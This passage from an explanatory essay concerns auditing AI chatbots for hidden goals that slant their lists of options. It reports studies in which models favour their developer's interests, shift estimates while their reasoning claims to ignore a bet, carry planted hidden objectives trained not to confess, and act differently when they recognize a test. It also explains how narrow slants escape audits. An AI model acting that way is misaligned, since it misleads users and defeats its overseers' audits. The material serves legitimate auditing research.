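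*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences can outweigh quality. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers and chose among the results. The researchers first compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Ten models favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service.

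They then compared items that differed by one requirement, such as two hotels, only one of which has a pool. The table shows how often the models chose the worse item when they chose exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

This is good evidence that differences in quality do not fully explain the preference. It is not conclusive because the judge that decided which requirements an item met saw only the item's title and a short excerpt. A model might avoid a site for a reason the excerpt doesn't show, such as poor refunds. Song and colleagues also used the same runs to classify the sources and count these choices, which may have widened the gap. But in all three kinds of search, the models also chose an identical item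 more often when it carried a preferred source's name.

The study also shows how such a preference can arise without any goal. When the researchers trained a model on pairs in which the better item usually came from one source, the model learned to favor that source. Balancing the pairs reduced an existing preference. Supplying details missing from the search results also reduced it, which suggests that models use a source's reputation to fill gaps. If the same is true of traffic advice, giving the chatbot local data on bus delays might do more than telling it to be fair.

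### Changing who benefits

Swapping names comes closer to testing for a goal when the name determines who gains. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote requests from a user who had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of better-paid but duller work at another. The user asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. The companies' names should not affect this list.

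Claude Fable 5 treated one well-known paper differently depending on whether Anthropic, its developer, was offering the user a job or already employed them. The paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the duller of two jobs. The model listed the paper in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favorable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic (60 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 53).

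This is direct evidence that a change in who benefits can change what a list contains. It also rules out ignorance as the explanation, because the model listed the paper often enough to show that it knew of it. Leaving out a known option is not by itself evidence of a purpose, since any model knows more options than fit in a list. The models that Malthouse and colleagues tested, for example, knew of L.L.Bean and still left it out of ordinary lists of jackets. This omission is suspicious because the lists changed between the two conditions.

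All the Anthropic models in the experiment leaned toward Anthropic, while OpenAI's models showed no lean toward OpenAI and Google's leaned slightly away from Google. The researchers caution that many of the biases they found are small, and that they developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make those models look worse than the others.

The lean was not always hidden, since Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic. It did so in only 6% when Anthropic was the current employer, and the other models almost never did.

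Agreement with the user cannot easily explain the result, because the user expressed the same doubts whichever company made the offer. It may partly explain the results of another experiment, in which models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so if the model ignored the bet, its estimates would fall on each side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's estimates fell on the "good" side about 90% of the time and GPT-5.6's about 58%. The lean was about as strong when the only stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 meters naked. The original bet alone could not have revealed an aim of sparing the user embarrassment, which is different from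 an aim of doing good in the world.

Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they would ignore the bet, then revised their estimate until it fell on the good side. Betley and colleagues cannot tell whether the models concealed the influence or failed to notice it. They consider it plausible that the lean is partly a side effect of intended training. Developers teach models to weigh certain values against a user's instructions, and those values may then affect answers where they shouldn't. Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave discusses the company's mission, but says Claude should not privilege the company's interests when helping users.

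Even with the names swapped, a model may favor arguments for taking a dull job at Anthropic because it associates the company with worthwhile work, not because it has a goal of helping the company. A stricter test would keep the name and reverse the company's interest, for example by saying that Anthropic has hired too many people and would be better off if the user declined. A model pursuing the company's interest should then argue against the move, while one with only the positive association would probably still favor it. The same applies to assistants that recommend themselves, as Claude models did in Parikh's audit.

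### Whether preferences carry over into behavior

A goal should affect more than one kind of answer. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this with five models. The researchers ranked 72 possible donation recipients by having each model choose which it preferred from every pair. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings based on preferences and on advice were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused to give advice more often when the choice involved lower-ranked recipients.

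The models' preferences had much less effect on their performance. The researchers gave them reading questions and told them each correct answer would earn money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required software tools, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

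Advice is the more relevant behavior for option sets, and it was very strongly linked to the models' preferences. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so matching answers show consistency more than the pursuit of a goal. The request for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. In a later version of the study, simulated users had priorities that matched or opposed the model's preferences, and the advice still followed the model's preferences, which suggests that agreement with the user is not the whole explanation. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned in training, not goals.

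*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, including policy proposals. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 92% of the remaining choices between policies. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a text won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

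Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of the comparisons they decided, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better texts, because simply urging them to make an effort produced the preferred text in 76.8% of comparisons. However, the models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when the prompt named no outcome.

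*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that the models had broadly similar preferences. Shared training text explains this similarity better than the developers' separate interests do.

The result is strong evidence against treating a model's ranking of policies as a set of goals it will work toward. The ranking could still affect the model's advice, since a model might put no extra effort into an essay for a policy it ranks high and still list that policy more often. Neither study tested whether a model's ranking predicts which policies it suggests when a user asks for ideas.

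Other comparisons of models' stated preferences with their behavior give mixed results. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compared which sources models rated as more credible with which sources they followed when facts conflicted. In 139 of 195 cases, the stated preference matched the behavior in direction but was stronger, and in 38 the two pointed in opposite directions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to give more weight to a partner's payoff and the environment in simple choice tasks than in strategic games. These results are another reason to collect a chatbot's lists instead of giving it a questionnaire.

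### Working back from choices to a goal

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and researchers can do the same with models. But a choice depends on beliefs as well as goals. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to estimate the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, to decide whether to diagnose it.

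In a simplified version of their method, which leaves out the option to defer the decision, a missed disease has cost *m*, a false alarm has cost *f*, and the disease has probability *p*. Diagnosing it has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should diagnose it whenever the probability of disease is above 20%. The researchers could use many pairs of a model's probability estimates and decisions to work out which ratio between the two harms best fitted its behavior.

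The same reasoning shows why a list alone reveals so little. Suppose a chatbot never recommends a congestion charge. It may estimate a 20% chance that the charge would work and weigh success and failure equally, or it may estimate a 60% chance and weigh failure more than one and a half times as heavily as success. Better evidence about congestion charges should change its advice in the first case, but might not in the second, because there the model is unusually averse to a failed charge.

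Yamin and colleagues found that the models' diagnoses were fairly consistent with some set of costs. But the costs the models said they would use did not match those that best explained their decisions. A chatbot's statement that it does or doesn't have a preference for signals is therefore weak evidence.

### Planting an objective and looking for it

An auditor who finds no hidden objective in a commercial chatbot can't tell whether it has none or the audit missed it. Researchers can test audit methods on models in which they have planted one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

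Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. Several of the behaviors would slant a list of policy options. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was skepticism toward AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws.

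The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. When the agent could only chat with the models, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. In one group of models, ordinary chat exposed the skepticism toward AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, while the text-continuation tool exposed it in 15.

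The agent's average score across all the tools depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. It was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

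These success rates do not measure false accusations, because an auditor could get nine of its ten guesses wrong without penalty. One technique, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, led models to admit to faults they did not have and reduced success to 22.3%. Before anyone relies on an auditor's finding, that auditor should examine models with nothing planted in them and report how often it finds something anyway.

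A successful audit in this test may also identify only a behavior, without showing that the model has a goal. A model that has learned to criticize AI laws has a slant, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the criticism shifts to match someone's interests when those interests change.

### How an audit can miss a lean

A narrow lean can escape an audit by chance. Suppose a chatbot slants its lists on 1% of questions, and an auditor asks 100 questions chosen at random. Each question has a 99% chance of missing the lean, so the chance that all of them miss it is

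0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a hidden objective slanted a model's options on one question in a hundred, more than a third of audits that sampled 100 questions at random would find nothing. An auditor would need 299 questions to reduce that risk below 5%, or about 3,000 if the slant affected only one question in a thousand.

An auditor who chooses questions deliberately needs far fewer of them. If the auditor suspects that the company's signal business matters and asks only about traffic, the lean might appear on 20% of questions. Ten questions would then miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). But this works only for objectives the auditor already suspects.

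The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognize a slanted answer from a single reply, which is seldom possible. The paper on reshaping jobs appeared in 50% of replies in one condition and 15% in the other. If the auditor compared one reply from each condition, the paper would appear in only the first reply in 42.5% of cases, in only the second in 7.5%, and in both or neither in the other 50%. With 30 replies from each, the auditor would expect 15 mentions against four or five, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Asking 299 questions this way would take almost 18,000 replies.

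Averages can hide slants that cancel out. If a chatbot scores +0.4 on 50 topics and −0.4 on another 50, its average is zero, although every topic has a slant. A chatbot that tells each official what she wants to hear could also look neutral on average if the officials disagree with one another. Testing each topic separately avoids this problem, but at the usual 5% threshold, about five of 100 topics would appear slanted even if the model had no slant. The auditor can collect new lists for the topics that appear slanted, since a false alarm would rarely occur twice on the same topic.

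More questions do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If the chatbot recognized half of the auditor's questions and gave balanced lists for those, the lean would show on only 0.5% of all the questions, and an audit of 100 questions would miss it 61% of the time. If it recognized them all, no number of questions would reveal the lean. When Betley and colleagues added a note that the bet about giraffes was part of an evaluation, the models' lean fell on average. However, Claude Opus 4.8 described the unlabeled bet as a test in only about 5% of its reasoning, so test recognition may not have affected the main results much. Audits that mix real requests from officials into ordinary traffic would be harder to recognize.

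### Whether the cause matters

One can argue that auditors should stop asking about a model's goals. An official whose list of options leaves out bus lanes is no better off if the omission was an accident. Researchers can measure an agenda effect without knowing the model's aims, and a company that waited for proof of a goal before fixing its lists might never fix them.

Some remedies also work regardless of what causes the slant. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, two AI agents compared answers that all came from the same model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents favored answers labeled with the names of more capable models. When the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, without the names, the bias disappeared. A city could similarly remove suppliers' names before asking a chatbot to compare bids.

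The argument fails for the company that has to repair the model, because the causes call for different repairs.

| Cause of the lean toward signals | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The base model and rivals' models have the same lean | Give the model a fuller list of measures to consider |
| Preference optimization | The lean grows during this stage | Balance the pairs of answers |
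| Agreement with the user | The lean disappears when the official leaves out her own view | Ask without stating a view |
| Signals are the better choice | Cities that retime signals do better than similar cities that choose other measures | None |
| A goal of raising sales | The lean follows the company's interests when they change | Retrain the model and test it in new situations |

A wrong diagnosis can do harm. If signals really are the best choice for most cities, balancing the lists would make the advice worse. If the model pursues sales, adding bus lanes to its lists would not be enough, because it could still describe them without enthusiasm or raise doubts about their cost, and the company could not safely use the same model to check the repair. Betley and colleagues warn that even a subtle bias toward a company's own models would undermine their use as monitors.

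Training a model to stop slanting its options is difficult even when the slant has been correctly diagnosed. Training usually rewards one answer at a time, but a single list of traffic measures may be reasonable even if the model would have written a different one for a rival's customer. The bias exists only in the differences between many such lists, and most policy questions have no correct list to reward.
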